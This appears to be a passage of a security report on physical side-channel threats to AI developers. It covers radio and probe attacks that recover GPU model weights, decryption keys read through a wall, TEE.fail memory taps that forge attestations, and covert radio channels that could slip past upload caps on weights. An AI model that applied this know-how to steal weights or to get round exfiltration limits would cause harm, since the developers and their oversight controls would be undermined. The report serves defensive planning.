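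The scores are from 2024, and some are already outdated. Distillation scored only 2 for criminal syndicates and industrial spies, but American agencies now accuse six China-based companies of doing it on an industrial scale. RAND had marked distillation as an attack whose nature could change very rapidly. It did not mark side channels this way, even though it thought attacks on AI models might become more specialised. Laboratory measurements on graphics processors are a better guide than the scores to how specialised those attacks have become.

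## Reading weights from a graphics processor's radio signal

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) give the strongest published evidence that an attacker can read weights directly from a processor's emanations. With a probe almost touching the chip, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small neural network. From a metre away, they got much weaker results on a language model. Neither machine contained any hostile code. A trillion-parameter model has about 3.5 billion times as many weights as that first layer, so the experiments' relevance to a frontier developer depends mostly on how the method scales.

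### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

A layer of a neural network mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products. The processor can't do a long sum in one step, so it keeps a running total in a register, a small store inside the chip, and overwrites the total as new products arrive:

new total = old total + weight × input

Overwriting a register takes more energy when more bits change. An attacker who knows the input and the old total can therefore calculate the new total for every possible weight and count how many bits would change.

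Suppose the register holds 5, which is 0101 in binary. If the weight is 1, an input of 1 raises the total to 6 (0110) and changes two digits, while an input of 2 raises it to 7 (0111) and changes only one. If the weight is 2, the first input changes one digit and the second changes two. If the signal is stronger when the input is 1, the weight is more likely to be 1 than 2.

A single trace reveals very little about a weight because the chip is performing thousands of other operations at the same time. The attacker therefore records many traces with different known inputs, predicts the signal each possible weight value would produce, and picks the value whose predictions correlate best with the measurements. An eight-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so trying them all is easy. The attacker then uses the recovered weight to calculate the next total and moves on to the next weight.

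The number of traces an attacker needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation. If extra noise cuts the correlation to a tenth, the attacker needs about a hundred times as many. The attacker also has to know the network's architecture and the inputs to each layer.

### With a probe at the chip

The method had already worked on graphics processors before 2026. In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues attacked two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for robots, drones and cameras. They removed the heat sinks, cooled the boards with a fan and placed a probe beside the chip. On the older board, a Jetson Nano, they extracted 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image-recognition network after ten days of recording, with up to 20 million traces. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, puts the ten-day total at about 15 million. On the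 newer Jetson Orin Nano, where the network used eight-bit weights, they extracted 316 parameters. These took 300,000 traces on average and 3 million at most.

Kraken also targeted the Orin Nano, but attacked its Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the multiplication in large models. These circuits carry out many multiplications at once, which normally makes the signal from any one of them hard to isolate. But the processor runs its threads in groups of 32, and many threads in a group multiply the same weight by different inputs, so a prediction that adds up all of these threads matches the signal much better than a prediction for one thread. The researchers could also combine several moments within a single trace when the chip reused the same weight.

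The test conditions favoured the attacker. The Orin Nano's chip has no metal lid, so the probe could sit directly over the circuits. The researchers also chose the inputs. Each total they measured depended on four weights, which together have about 4.3 billion possible values. Setting three of the four inputs to zero cut this to 256 guesses for one weight. They thought an attack on all four weights at once would probably need more traces.

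*Kraken* gives two conflicting averages in consecutive sentences, 300,000 traces per weight and then 100,000, and does not explain the difference. The first figure may belong to the earlier attack, since *BarraCUDA* also reports an average of 300,000 for eight-bit weights on the same board. If so, the improvement is about threefold. *Kraken* compares its attack with the "millions" of traces that BarraCUDA required, but that number better fits the older board, or the worst cases on the newer one. A threefold gain would still be respectable, because the later attack faced a faster clock and a more parallel circuit.

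The lowest figure in *Kraken*, about 10,000 traces, is for one weight and comes from combining three moments in each trace. It reflects the attack's performance at a good spot on the chip, not the average number of traces required.

### From a metre away, through glass

The far-field experiments matter more for a decision about shielding, because an attacker on the far side of a wall cannot hold a probe against the chip. Horvath and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B, a public language model with about a billion parameters, on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card. They left the card's heat sink in place and put an antenna 25 centimetres from the chip in open air, and later 100 centimetres away with glass in between.

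First they tested whether the signal depended on the weights. They recorded some traces with one weight held constant and others with it set to random values, then used a t-test, which checks whether two sets of measurements differ by more than chance would explain. With 300,000 traces, the sets differed clearly, so some information about the weight was reaching the antenna. This doesn't mean an attacker could work out what the weight was. A thief couldn't run the test on a victim's machine, because it requires changing the weight at will.

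Horvath and colleagues then tried to recover actual values, but gave the attacker a large advantage by assuming that the first seven weights in each of three matrices were already known. The attack looked only for the eighth, which left 5,106 candidates. The researchers recorded 2 million traces at 100 centimetres through the glass, using 4,000 different inputs repeated 500 times each. The attack ranked the correct value first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third (0, 4 and 11 in the paper, which counts from zero). They call this a proof of concept and write that exploiting the leakage is "not yet practical".

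Without the seven known weights, the attacker would have to search up to 2^44 (about 18 trillion) combinations for a single weight and hold part of the calculation constant from trace to trace. The researchers doubted that anyone could easily do this to a language model.

It is unclear how quickly the attack would weaken with distance. One million traces at 25 centimetres in open air gave better results than two million at 100 centimetres through glass. In free space, moving the antenna from one metre to ten cuts the received power to a hundredth, so getting the same partial result at ten metres might take something like 200 million traces. That estimate is shaky because the antenna may not have been in the far field. The researchers treated the chip, which is 2.5 centimetres across, as the source and so placed the far-field boundary about a centimetre from it, but they acknowledged that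 something else might be radiating. If the source were a 30-centimetre circuit board, their formula would put the boundary at 1.5 metres, and the simple rule for loss with distance might not hold at any point they measured.

Horvath and colleagues note that metal shielding would solve the far-field problem. It would not stop a probe inside the shielded room, so shielding a data hall would block the attack that identified one weight out of three but not the one that recovered an entire layer.

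### From 288 weights to a trillion

Suppose a model has a trillion eight-bit weights and recovering each one takes 100,000 traces, the lower of Kraken's averages. The number of traces attackers must record depends on whether they can reuse traces across many weights or need new ones for each.

| | The same traces serve every weight | Each weight needs new traces |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 100,000 | 10^17 |
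| Recording, at 17 traces a second | 1.6 hours | about 180 million years |
| Computing, at five minutes a weight | 9.5 million years on one graphics card | 9.5 million years on one graphics card |

The recording speed is based on 15 million traces in ten days, and the computing time is what BarraCUDA took for an eight-bit weight.

An attacker can realistically reuse the same traces for all the weights in a layer, because every run of the network uses all of them and each trace therefore carries a little information about each weight. BarraCUDA recorded its traces once and then worked through the weights. In a fully connected layer, where every input feeds every node, it could reuse the same recordings for all 512 nodes. The right-hand column therefore greatly overstates the difficulty of stealing a single layer.

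Neither Jetson experiment supports the left-hand column for a complete frontier model. *Kraken* demonstrates recovery of one small layer whose inputs the researchers chose. It describes extracting a full model as a challenging problem, largely because of the computing required.

Computing is a weaker barrier than the table suggests, because an attacker can divide the work among many cards. The work would take about 83 billion card-hours. At an illustrative price of ten cents per card-hour, it would cost $8.3 billion, roughly eight times the budget RAND assigns to an OC5 operation. Software that ran ten times faster would bring the cost within that budget.

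Network depth is a more serious obstacle. The BarraCUDA researchers expected that deeper layers would need no more traces than the early ones. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of the same people, reports that they need many more. The team simulated attacks on trained image-recognition networks and gave the attacker noise-free measurements. An eight-layer network took 5,000 traces to copy well enough to match its accuracy, and an 11-layer network took 20,000. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 traces were not enough, and the computing for that attempt cost more than $5,000.

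Weights are harder to recover than encryption keys, mainly because of how neural networks calculate. An attacker needs varied inputs to tell two candidate weights apart, but a network discards information as it works, so the numbers reaching its later layers vary less. When a processor adds a tiny product to a large running total, it may also round the product away, so that several different weights give exactly the same result. Attacks on encryption face neither problem because ciphers are designed to scramble data thoroughly. In the same simulation, the attack recovered a standard cipher's key from fewer than ten traces.

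Going from eight layers to 11 quadrupled the number of traces needed. At that rate, the 21-layer network would have needed about 2 million, which is consistent with the failure at 200,000, and a 100-layer network would need around 10^22. Extrapolating from a few small image networks to a frontier language model, whose layers work differently, deserves little trust, though nobody has shown that the growth levels off.

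Noise makes extraction even harder. When Qaiss and colleagues set the noise to a realistic level, based on the BarraCUDA measurements, more than 10 million traces were not enough to extract even the first layer of a trained network. They knew of no attack that had extracted every layer of a trained model of realistic depth from a small device like the Jetson boards. Adnan Siraj Rakin, who has worked on recovering weights through side channels, wrote in Computer Architecture Today that no existing side channel can reliably recover the weights of a large language model at scale.

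### What changes in a data hall

The experiments used one chip that the researchers controlled, but a frontier model runs across many chips at once, in a hall that may hold thousands. Horvath and colleagues suggested in *BarraCUDA* that an attacker could cover a larger processor with several probes, one for each active section of the chip. The Orin Nano has eight such sections, and Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre processor, has 132. The attacker would need a set of probes for every chip that holds part of the model, or would have to move the probes from chip to chip.

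An antenna farther away picks up the signals from all the processor's calculations together. In a simulation for *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) found that the signal from one multiplying unit became negligible compared with the rest once more than 16 units ran in parallel. Correlation analysis can sometimes succeed even with a very weak signal, so 16 is not a hard limit. But they describe localised measurements as necessary for highly parallel accelerators, and an attacker outside the building can't make those.

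Batching, in which a processor handles many customers' requests together, has a less certain effect. In *BarraCUDA*, a batch of 16 raised the number of traces needed only from about 300,000 to 500,000. But a large chip can process more of a batch at once than a small one, which handles most of it in sequence. The t-tests in *Kraken* used batches of 32 and 128, but every request in a batch was identical. A real service would mix the attacker's request with others whose contents the attacker doesn't know.

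The attacker's hardest problem may be not knowing the inputs. They can open an account and send their own prompts, although they would also have to learn which machine was answering. A language model first uses a table to replace each token with a fixed list of numbers, which then go into the first layer. Anyone can read this table for a public model like Llama, but a proprietary model's table is part of the secret weights, so an attacker who knows the prompt still doesn't know the inputs even to the first layer. The attacker also can't set chosen inputs to zero, as the near-field attack required.

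Kimi K3 uses only about one in 27 of its weights for each token. If it used all its weights equally often, an attacker would need about 27 times as many tokens to collect the same amount of data on each weight as for a model that uses every weight for every token.

Horvath and colleagues also warn that removing the heat sink from a powerful card can damage it or make it shut down, which could expose the attack. Someone who can get into a data hall, open a server and work on a running processor can usually steal the model in an easier way, such as taking a drive. But if a facility encrypts the weights everywhere except inside the processor, a near-field probe might be one of the few physical attacks left.

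### When a thief needs only part of the model

Horvath and colleagues respond to the argument from size by arguing that a thief may not need all the weights. Many companies adapt a public model to their own purposes with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the public weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights whose effect is added to them. A thief can download the public weights and needs to steal only the extra ones.

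LoRA greatly reduces the number of weights an attacker must recover. For a matrix with d rows and d columns, it trains two thin matrices with 2dr weights in total, where r is a small number the company chooses. If d is 4,096 and r is 8, there are 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million, or one in 256. A model with 100 such matrices would have about 6.6 million secret weights. At five minutes per weight, 100 graphics cards could work through them in about seven and a half months. A well-funded attacker could manage the computing if the measurements were good enough.

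*Kraken* doesn't show that an attacker could recover an adaptation's weights this way. Its far-field experiment targeted Llama's own weights and assumed that the attacker already knew seven out of eight of them. Still, such theft is a real concern for a company that puts a valuable adaptation of a public model on a device in a customer's possession.

This argument matters little to the developer of a proprietary frontier model, because the model has no public part to download. Horvath and colleagues themselves say that the attacker must then recover all the weights. The argument could apply if a thief had already stolen one version of a model and wanted a lightly modified successor, but the first theft would already have done most of the damage.

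A thief might settle for an approximate copy. Qaiss and colleagues found that copies with many slightly wrong weights could match the original's accuracy and required far fewer traces than exact copies. Recovering even a few layers reduced the data needed to train the rest. This is the most promising direction for attackers, and Rakin also recommends it as a realistic goal for researchers. But the simulation's trace counts, including those that grew quickly with depth, were already for approximate copies. Someone who only wants a model that behaves like the original can also use distillation, which can be done remotely.

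### Architectures, prompts and answers

Other secrets in the same machines are much smaller than the weights, and researchers have recovered them more easily. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues reconstructed neural network architectures from the radio signals of five consumer graphics cards. Their receiver could fit in a backpack and worked from up to six metres away. Overall, they identified the number and types of layers with 97.6% accuracy, and the settings of each layer with 94.0%. With a concrete wall in the way, the figures for one of the cards were 96.1% and 85.7%. At seven metres, layer accuracy for that card dropped to 42.3%.

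An architecture leaks at this range because each type of layer uses memory in its own pattern, which shows up in the strength of the signal over time. The attacker has to recognise a sequence of familiar patterns rather than recover billions of separate weights. Xiao and colleagues left open how to separate the signals when a model runs on several processors, as frontier models do. A thief needs the architecture as well as the weights, so recovering it this way would help someone who stole the weights by another route.

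The text that passes through a model is another small secret. Horvath and colleagues could tell from their far-field recordings how many tokens the language model had generated. They also found signs that the inputs leaked, using 50,000 traces, compared with the 300,000 they used for weights. These counts are not a like-for-like comparison, because they varied the entire input in the input test but only one weight in the weight test.

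Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, tried to recover the text a model generated. They ran a small Llama model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and placed a near-field probe under the board. They recorded 120,750 traces, each while the model produced one of 50 words related to health or privacy, such as "cancer" or "depression", and trained a classifier on most of the traces. Given a single new trace, the classifier picked the right word 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing.

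Words missing from the training data were harder to identify. A second system ranked all 128,256 tokens in the model's vocabulary and placed the correct one in the top 100 in 67% of cases, with a median rank of 54. That is far better than chance and would often reveal the subject of a conversation, but it wouldn't give an eavesdropper a readable transcript.

Alhalawani and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the user's prompt, and recovered its secret keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 attempts. This is less impressive than it sounds, because every prompt told the model to say "hello" followed by the keyword, so the model was also producing the keyword when the probe recorded it. A long private prompt followed by an unrelated answer would be a much better test.

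These attacks had advantages that a spy outside a frontier data centre would lack. The researchers fixed the processor's clock speed, used an electronic trigger to line up the traces, and attacked an ordinary processor instead of a more parallel graphics chip. They also used the model's public weights to rank the full vocabulary and reconstruct prompts. An attacker targeting a proprietary model would need to have the weights already or find a substitute for them.

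A model's answers are much smaller than its weights, so their size protects them far less from this kind of theft. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes 17 bits, so an answer of 1,000 tokens contains at most about two kilobytes, while the model takes up a terabyte or more. A developer's own researchers may discuss unpublished training methods with a model, and a few pages of that could be valuable to a competitor. If they run the model on a workstation near an outside wall, that room may warrant emanation protection before the server hall does.

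## Stealing a key instead of the weights

A developer that encrypts its weights makes the decryption key almost as valuable to a thief as the model. The key is also far easier to carry off, since a terabyte of weights contains about 31 billion times as many bits as a 256-bit key. The possibility of stealing a key is the main answer to the argument that emanations leak data too slowly to matter. The BarraCUDA attack took ten days beside a chip to extract two layers of a small network, but another team read nearly all of a decryption key from the next room in 3.3 seconds.

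### A key read through a wall

*ECDH Key-Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Electromagnetic Attacks on PCs* (Genkin, Pachmanov and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack on an unmodified Lenovo laptop running the code library behind GnuPG, a popular program for encrypting email and files. This is the $3,000 attack that RAND cites as evidence that such attacks are getting cheaper. The researchers placed a loop antenna on the other side of an ordinary 15-centimetre partition wall with metal studs, directly opposite the laptop's voltage regulator, and connected it to amplifiers and a software-controlled radio. They listened at around 2 megahertz, roughly a thousandth of the processor's clock speed, so they didn't need fast, expensive equipment.

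The target was ECDH, a form of encryption based on elliptic curves, which are sets of points that a computer can add by a fixed rule. To decrypt a message, the laptop multiplied a point in the message by its secret key. The library wrote the key as a string of digits, each 0, 1 or −1, and worked through them one by one. For each digit, it doubled a running total, then added the point if the digit was 1 or the point's negative if the digit was −1. Doublings and additions left different patterns in the radio signal, so a doubling with no addition after it revealed a 0.

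The researchers told 1 from −1 by sending the laptop a message whose point had an unusually small coordinate. The library multiplied by that short number when the digit was 1 and by its negative when the digit was −1. The negative is long because the arithmetic wraps around like a clock. On a clock with 1,009 hours, for example, the negative of 3 is 1,006. Multiplying by the long number changed the signal slightly.

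One recording was too noisy to read, so the researchers had the laptop decrypt the same message 66 times, taking about a twentieth of a second each time, and combined the recordings. They recovered all but the first five digits of the key, with two errors. A thief could finish by trial and error, since there are at most about 130 million ways to fill in the missing digits and correct the two wrong ones, and a computer can check each guess against the victim's public key.

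Genkin and colleagues expected the equipment to become even cheaper. For an earlier attack on two other encryption methods, they had built a $300 receiver that fits inside a piece of pita bread. LEISec, their laboratory, reports that it took a few seconds to extract keys this way from 50 centimetres away. They had also extracted keys with a microphone from several metres away, and by measuring the voltage at the far end of a cable plugged into the laptop.

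The attack had important limits. The victim had to decrypt a message the attacker had chosen, although an attacker could arrange this by email because some mail programs decrypted incoming messages automatically. The researchers also picked a laptop model with a particularly clear signal. GnuPG's developers released a corrected library when the findings came out. It performs an addition after every doubling, needed or not, so the order of operations no longer depends on the key. This is slower but defeats the attack. An attacker could have defeated a common alternative, making doublings look like additions, by sending two chosen messages instead of one.

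A developer's key server is a harder target than that laptop. It is usually much farther from anyone outside the building and surrounded by other running machines. If it answers only authenticated machines, a stranger can't make it decrypt a chosen message. Developers also encrypt large files with symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and Genkin and colleagues listed attacks on those ciphers in PCs as an open problem. The listener would have plenty of repetitions to work with, though, because decrypting a terabyte with a standard symmetric cipher means using the key on 62.5 billion blocks of data.

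Genkin and colleagues doubted that most attackers would go to this trouble when software had so many flaws. They thought their work mattered most for systems carefully protected against software attacks.

### What the thief still needs

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains how a developer can keep a model's weights encrypted everywhere except where the model runs. One key encrypts the weights, and a second key, held by a key management service, commonly encrypts the first. To load the model, a server proves its identity to the service, which decrypts the weight key and sends it to the server.

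Because the encryption is strong, the developer can keep the encrypted file somewhere less secure, such as ordinary cloud storage. That makes the file easier to steal than unencrypted weights would be, but a thief still has to move a terabyte or more out of the developer's systems. Emanations don't help with that step, which normally takes a network intrusion, an insider or a compromised supplier.

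A thief can steal the key and the encrypted file at different times. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of attackers who "harvest now, decrypt later", storing an encrypted model until they can decrypt it. A key captured two years later would still decrypt the file, though a competitor might no longer want the model by then.

A stolen key can also give a thief access to accounts rather than decrypt files. In the Storm-0558 attack on Microsoft's Outlook, which RAND lists as a supply-chain attack, intruders used a stolen cryptographic key to forge login tokens and get into the accounts of dozens of organisations. An equivalent key at an AI developer might let a thief log in and copy the weights unencrypted, but the thief would still need a network connection to the system that accepts the key.

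An attacker also has easier ways to get the weight key than capturing emanations. If the key service runs in the developer's cloud account, someone who takes over an administrator's login can edit the access policy to give themselves permission to decrypt. They don't need to learn the key that the service holds.

As an invented example, suppose a thief has a 30% chance of copying the encrypted file and a 40% chance of hijacking an administrator's account. Emanations have a 20% chance of revealing a key, and that key has a 50% chance of opening the copied file, so emanations have a 10% chance of yielding a working key. The thief needs the file and at least one way to unlock it, so the chance of theft is 0.3 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9), or about 14%.

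| What the developer does | Chance of theft |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.8% |
| Stops emanations completely | 12.0% |
| Cuts the administrator route from 40% to 5% | 4.4% |
| Cuts the chance of copying the file from 30% to 10% | 4.6% |
| Stops emanations and cuts the administrator route to 5% | 1.5% |

Protecting the encrypted file reduces the risk from every way of getting the key, including ways that nobody has thought of. Stopping emanations reduces the risk only a little at first, but it removes about two thirds of the risk that remains once the developer has secured its administrators' accounts. The calculation treats the steps as independent, which probably overstates the importance of emanations. An intruder who can copy the file is often close to controlling an administrator's account too, and would have less need to capture emanations.

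### Cheaper ways to protect a key

Leak-resistant software is the cheapest defence, because it often needs only an update. Besides using a fixed order of operations, programmers can randomise the calculation. One method changes the secret number before each decryption without changing the answer, which would have stopped Genkin and colleagues from combining 66 recordings but wouldn't stop an attack that needed only one. Another disguises the incoming message, which defeats attacks that rely on chosen messages but requires two multiplications instead of one. Both methods protect only updated programs, and only against leaks that programmers anticipated.

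Changing keys often limits how many recordings a listener can collect of any one key. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the server supplies a temporary public key, which the service uses to encrypt the weight key before sending it. If the server makes a new temporary key for every request, a listener gets only one chance to record its private half in use. The weight key is harder to change because the developer must re-encrypt terabytes of weights. Changing only the outer key is quick, but it doesn't stop a thief who already has the weight key and the encrypted file.

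A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally without releasing them. RAND lists ways of breaking into such devices, including drilling, acid, electromagnetic probes and power measurements. It thinks probably only large organisations develop this expertise, but skilled state attackers can. A module also carries out requests from anyone with permission to use it, so it doesn't stop an attacker who has hijacked an administrator's account. And once the module has unlocked the weight key for a server, that key is outside the module.

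For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service disconnected except when a server has to load the weights. They propose this to prevent unauthorised decryption requests, but it would also leave a listener very little to record. It is better suited to a model that a few servers load once and keep in memory than to a public service that starts new servers all day.

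A developer could also shield only the machines that handle keys. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list key servers among the equipment an organisation might put in a shielded rack or room. A rack 60 centimetres wide, 1.2 metres deep and 2 metres high has a surface of about 9 square metres, while a hall 100 metres long, 50 metres wide and 8 metres high has about 12,400, or 1,400 times as much. The hall also needs many more openings for power and cooling, though the cables into the rack would still need filters.

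This saving conflicts with RAND's rules for SL4 and SL5. At those levels, the processor that runs the model must generate and store the key inside its own protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this effectively requires the key service to run there too. Every server that loads the weights then handles a key, so shielding them all means shielding the compute hall. One shielded rack makes the most sense for a developer below SL4, but such a developer usually has more urgent things to fix. At SL4 and above, a developer would need to show that a separate, shielded key server is at least as safe as keeping the key in the processor.

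### Touching the machine instead

Confidential computing runs code in a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which even the server's operating system can't read. The key service releases the weight key only to a server with a valid attestation, a signed proof of what code is running in the TEE. This protects strongly against an intruder who has taken over the server's software, but much less against somebody who can attach hardware to the server.

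*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, first disclosed in October 2025, that places a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot. The processor encrypts everything it sends to memory, but on the latest server chips the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. When an Intel processor signs an attestation, it looks up entries in a table according to successive pieces of a secret number. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry as the program filled the table, then used those records to identify which entries it read back. They obtained the signing key from a single signature.

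The device cost under $1,000 to build with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron, although earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. An attacker needs physical access to a server and control of its operating system kernel, the core software that manages memory. The Intel machines use at least eight memory modules, and the device can watch only one channel, so the attacker has to move the secret data onto that channel and pause the program at the right moments. According to a news report quoted in Schneier (2025), *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attack takes three minutes.

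An attacker with the signing key can forge an attestation for any machine. Chuang and colleagues combined forged attestations with a genuine Nvidia one from another computer. This let them run programs on an unprotected graphics processor while passing the checks for Nvidia's confidential computing.

If a developer's key service trusts any genuine processor that reports the right code, a thief could do the soldering at home on a server they had bought, then request the key to the model weights over the network. The developer can prevent this by listing the individual processors that may receive keys. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists or checking where a machine is. A company that owns its data centre should find this easier than those projects do, because it knows which machines it has installed.

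The attack taps the memory of the main processor. A data-centre graphics processor normally has its memory inside the same package, so there is no slot for a thief to use. How much this protects the weights depends on the system's design. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the graphics processor, so both the key and the weights pass through the more exposed chip. In another, only the graphics processor can use the key, but outsiders can't easily judge how well it would protect that key. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that only one component of Nvidia's system was open source, and has to speculate about how some of the rest worked.

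The chipmakers do not regard any of this as a flaw they must fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix because the company excludes physical attacks from what its product is meant to stop. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position and lists three recent generations of Xeon server processors that the research covers. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption on existing chips with an update. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that Nvidia also excludes physical attacks. This position is reasonable if guards keep strangers away from the servers, but it falls short of SL4, where RAND wants the TEE itself to resist physical attacks.

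| | Listening through a wall | Tapping the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Genkin and colleagues | Chuang and colleagues |
| Where the attacker must be | in the next room | at a server |
| Equipment | about $3,000 | under $1,000 |
| What else the attacker needs | a way to send chosen messages | control of the kernel |
| Time | 3.3 seconds of signal | about three minutes |
| What a search might find | an antenna next door | a device in a memory slot |
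| Remedy | a software update | new chips, or strict control of access and attestation |

An attacker who can reach a server and control its kernel would usually do better to tap the memory than to use an antenna. A tap reads the exact data travelling to and from memory, whereas an antenna picks up a faint signal mixed with others. The tap also works on much newer machines than the 2016 attack did. Shielding the room would not stop a tap, so a developer worried about keys should pay for locked racks, tamper sensors and a list of approved processors before it pays for metal walls. If the server doesn't use confidential computing, an attacker who controls the kernel can read the key or the weights without extra hardware.

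Listening is the better choice for a spy who can get into the next room but not the server room, perhaps by renting the office on the other side of a shared wall. Distance protects against this as well as shielding does, and a developer still planning its building can put the key servers in the middle at almost no cost.

### Secrets small enough to fit on a screen

Like a key, a training technique can be small enough to send quickly. A one-page description of 3,000 characters takes 24 seconds at 1 kilobit per second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue in a July 2026 report that a stolen technique can be more valuable than any single model because a thief can use it to improve one model after another. However, the thief needs more computing power, data and engineers to apply a technique than to benefit from stolen weights. A technique also loses value once other researchers discover it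 independently.

These secrets are mostly in places where people work. Researchers write them on whiteboards, display them on laptops and discuss them in meetings. A compute hall runs the resulting code, but it has few screens to read and few conversations to overhear.

A spy outside an office can often get sensitive information by watching or listening, without decoding any emanations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite experiments at 46 companies in eight countries in which testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The same report mentions a directional microphone with an effective range of 150 metres, and researchers who recovered speech from high-speed video of a vibrating crisp packet. Another team has read a phone's screen from its electromagnetic signal, but radio interception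 makes sense mainly when the spy can't see the screen directly.

The most useful protection for an office is therefore quite ordinary. At their third level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend blocking the view through windows, for instance with blinds or privacy film. At the fourth, they add privacy filters on exposed screens, soundproof rooms for the most sensitive discussions and a ban on personal devices in some research areas. They also recommend radio shielding at that level for selected places, such as key servers, secure meeting rooms and training clusters. Training clusters could include a compute hall, so their concern is not limited to offices. But a meeting room 5 metres long, 4 metres wide and 3 metres high has less than 1% as much surface to shield as the hall in the earlier example, and a listener who picked up a few minutes of a meeting might learn something valuable,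 while a few minutes of signal from the hall would yield almost none of the weights.

Even in offices, other protections should come before shielding. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect side channels to be most useful for stealing the keys and passwords that protect research files, and the experts at their workshop ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat. Shielding a meeting room does not stop a researcher from explaining an idea discussed there to a friendly stranger at a conference.

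## Emanations as a way out of an isolated network

If a thief's code is already running on a machine that handles the weights, it can read them directly, without capturing a key or decoding a faint signal. The thief still has to get a terabyte out of the building, which would take hours over an ordinary network connection. If the developer cuts or narrows that connection, a covert channel that uses the machine's own emanations is one of the few remaining ways out. Better network security therefore makes emanations more useful to an attacker, but it doesn't increase the rate at which they can carry data.

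### Limits on outgoing data

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposed capping the total data that can leave the servers that answer customers' requests. If the cap were low enough, even an attacker who completely controlled those servers couldn't get the weights out. This could work because a model's answers take up far less space than its weights. In May 2025, Anthropic described such limits as part of its own security and said it expected eventually to set them low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected.

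Developers may be able to lower the caps further by compressing the answers. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues reduced a model's answers to about 3% of their original size by asking the model for a shorter version and compressing the result. Developers could also let a message out only if it matches a request that came in, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends.

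At SL5, RAND allows no more than 50 gigabytes a month to leave a completely isolated network, counting every form of communication, and several people must approve each transfer. On its own, this cap is looser than the 5% a year that RAND suggests for SL4. It would let a terabyte out in 20 months, at a continuous rate of about 154 kilobits per second, whereas the SL4 cap works out at 13 kilobits per second for a terabyte of weights. The SL5 rule is stricter overall mainly because people review what leaves. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disruptive.

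In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could now build SL5 facilities for running trained models with proven technologies. Its design uses data diodes, which let data through in one direction only. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also relies on a physical cap that holds even if nobody detects the theft. But malicious code can bypass a cap on a cable by sending data by radio.

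### The ceiling on a hidden channel

The most detailed public analysis of this problem for AI data centres is MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The survey starts from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which sets an upper limit on how fast any signal can carry data through noise:

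C = B × log2(1 + SNR)

C is the channel's capacity in bits per second. B is its bandwidth, the width in hertz of the frequency range the signal occupies. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the signal's power at the receiver divided by the noise power. The logarithm is base 2 because capacity is measured in bits. Real equipment never quite reaches the limit, so a defender who uses that limit to estimate the leak rate errs on the safe side.

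The table applies the formula to a band of 10 kilohertz, which MIRI uses as an example for a power cable.

| Signal compared with noise | Capacity | Time to move 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as strong | 67 kilobits per second | 3.8 years |
| 10 times as strong | 35 kilobits per second | 7.3 years |
| equally strong | 10 kilobits per second | 25 years |
| a tenth as strong | 1.4 kilobits per second | 184 years |
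| a hundredth as strong | 0.14 kilobits per second | about 1,800 years |

Each row weakens the signal by another 10 decibels. The first 10 decibels halve the capacity, but once the signal is weaker than the noise, every further 10 decibels cut the capacity to about a tenth. A little shielding around a strong transmitter therefore reduces capacity by a much smaller factor than the same shielding would where the signal is already faint.

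### What laboratory channels achieve

MIRI's main radio example is BitJabber, a 2020 laboratory attack that used a computer's ordinary memory to produce a radio signal. It sent 300 kilobits per second at very close range and 100 kilobits per second through 15 centimetres of concrete. MIRI's author knew of no faster radio channel that uses only standard hardware. The experiments used memory two generations older than the kind in the latest servers, so the rates in a real data hall could be quite different.

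At 300 kilobits per second, a terabyte takes about 309 days. At 100, it takes about 926 days, or two and a half years.

MIRI proposes limiting every hidden channel to a few kilobits per second instead of trying to eliminate it. At 5 kilobits per second, sending out a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at eight bits each, would take more than three years, and sending out a terabyte would take 51 years.

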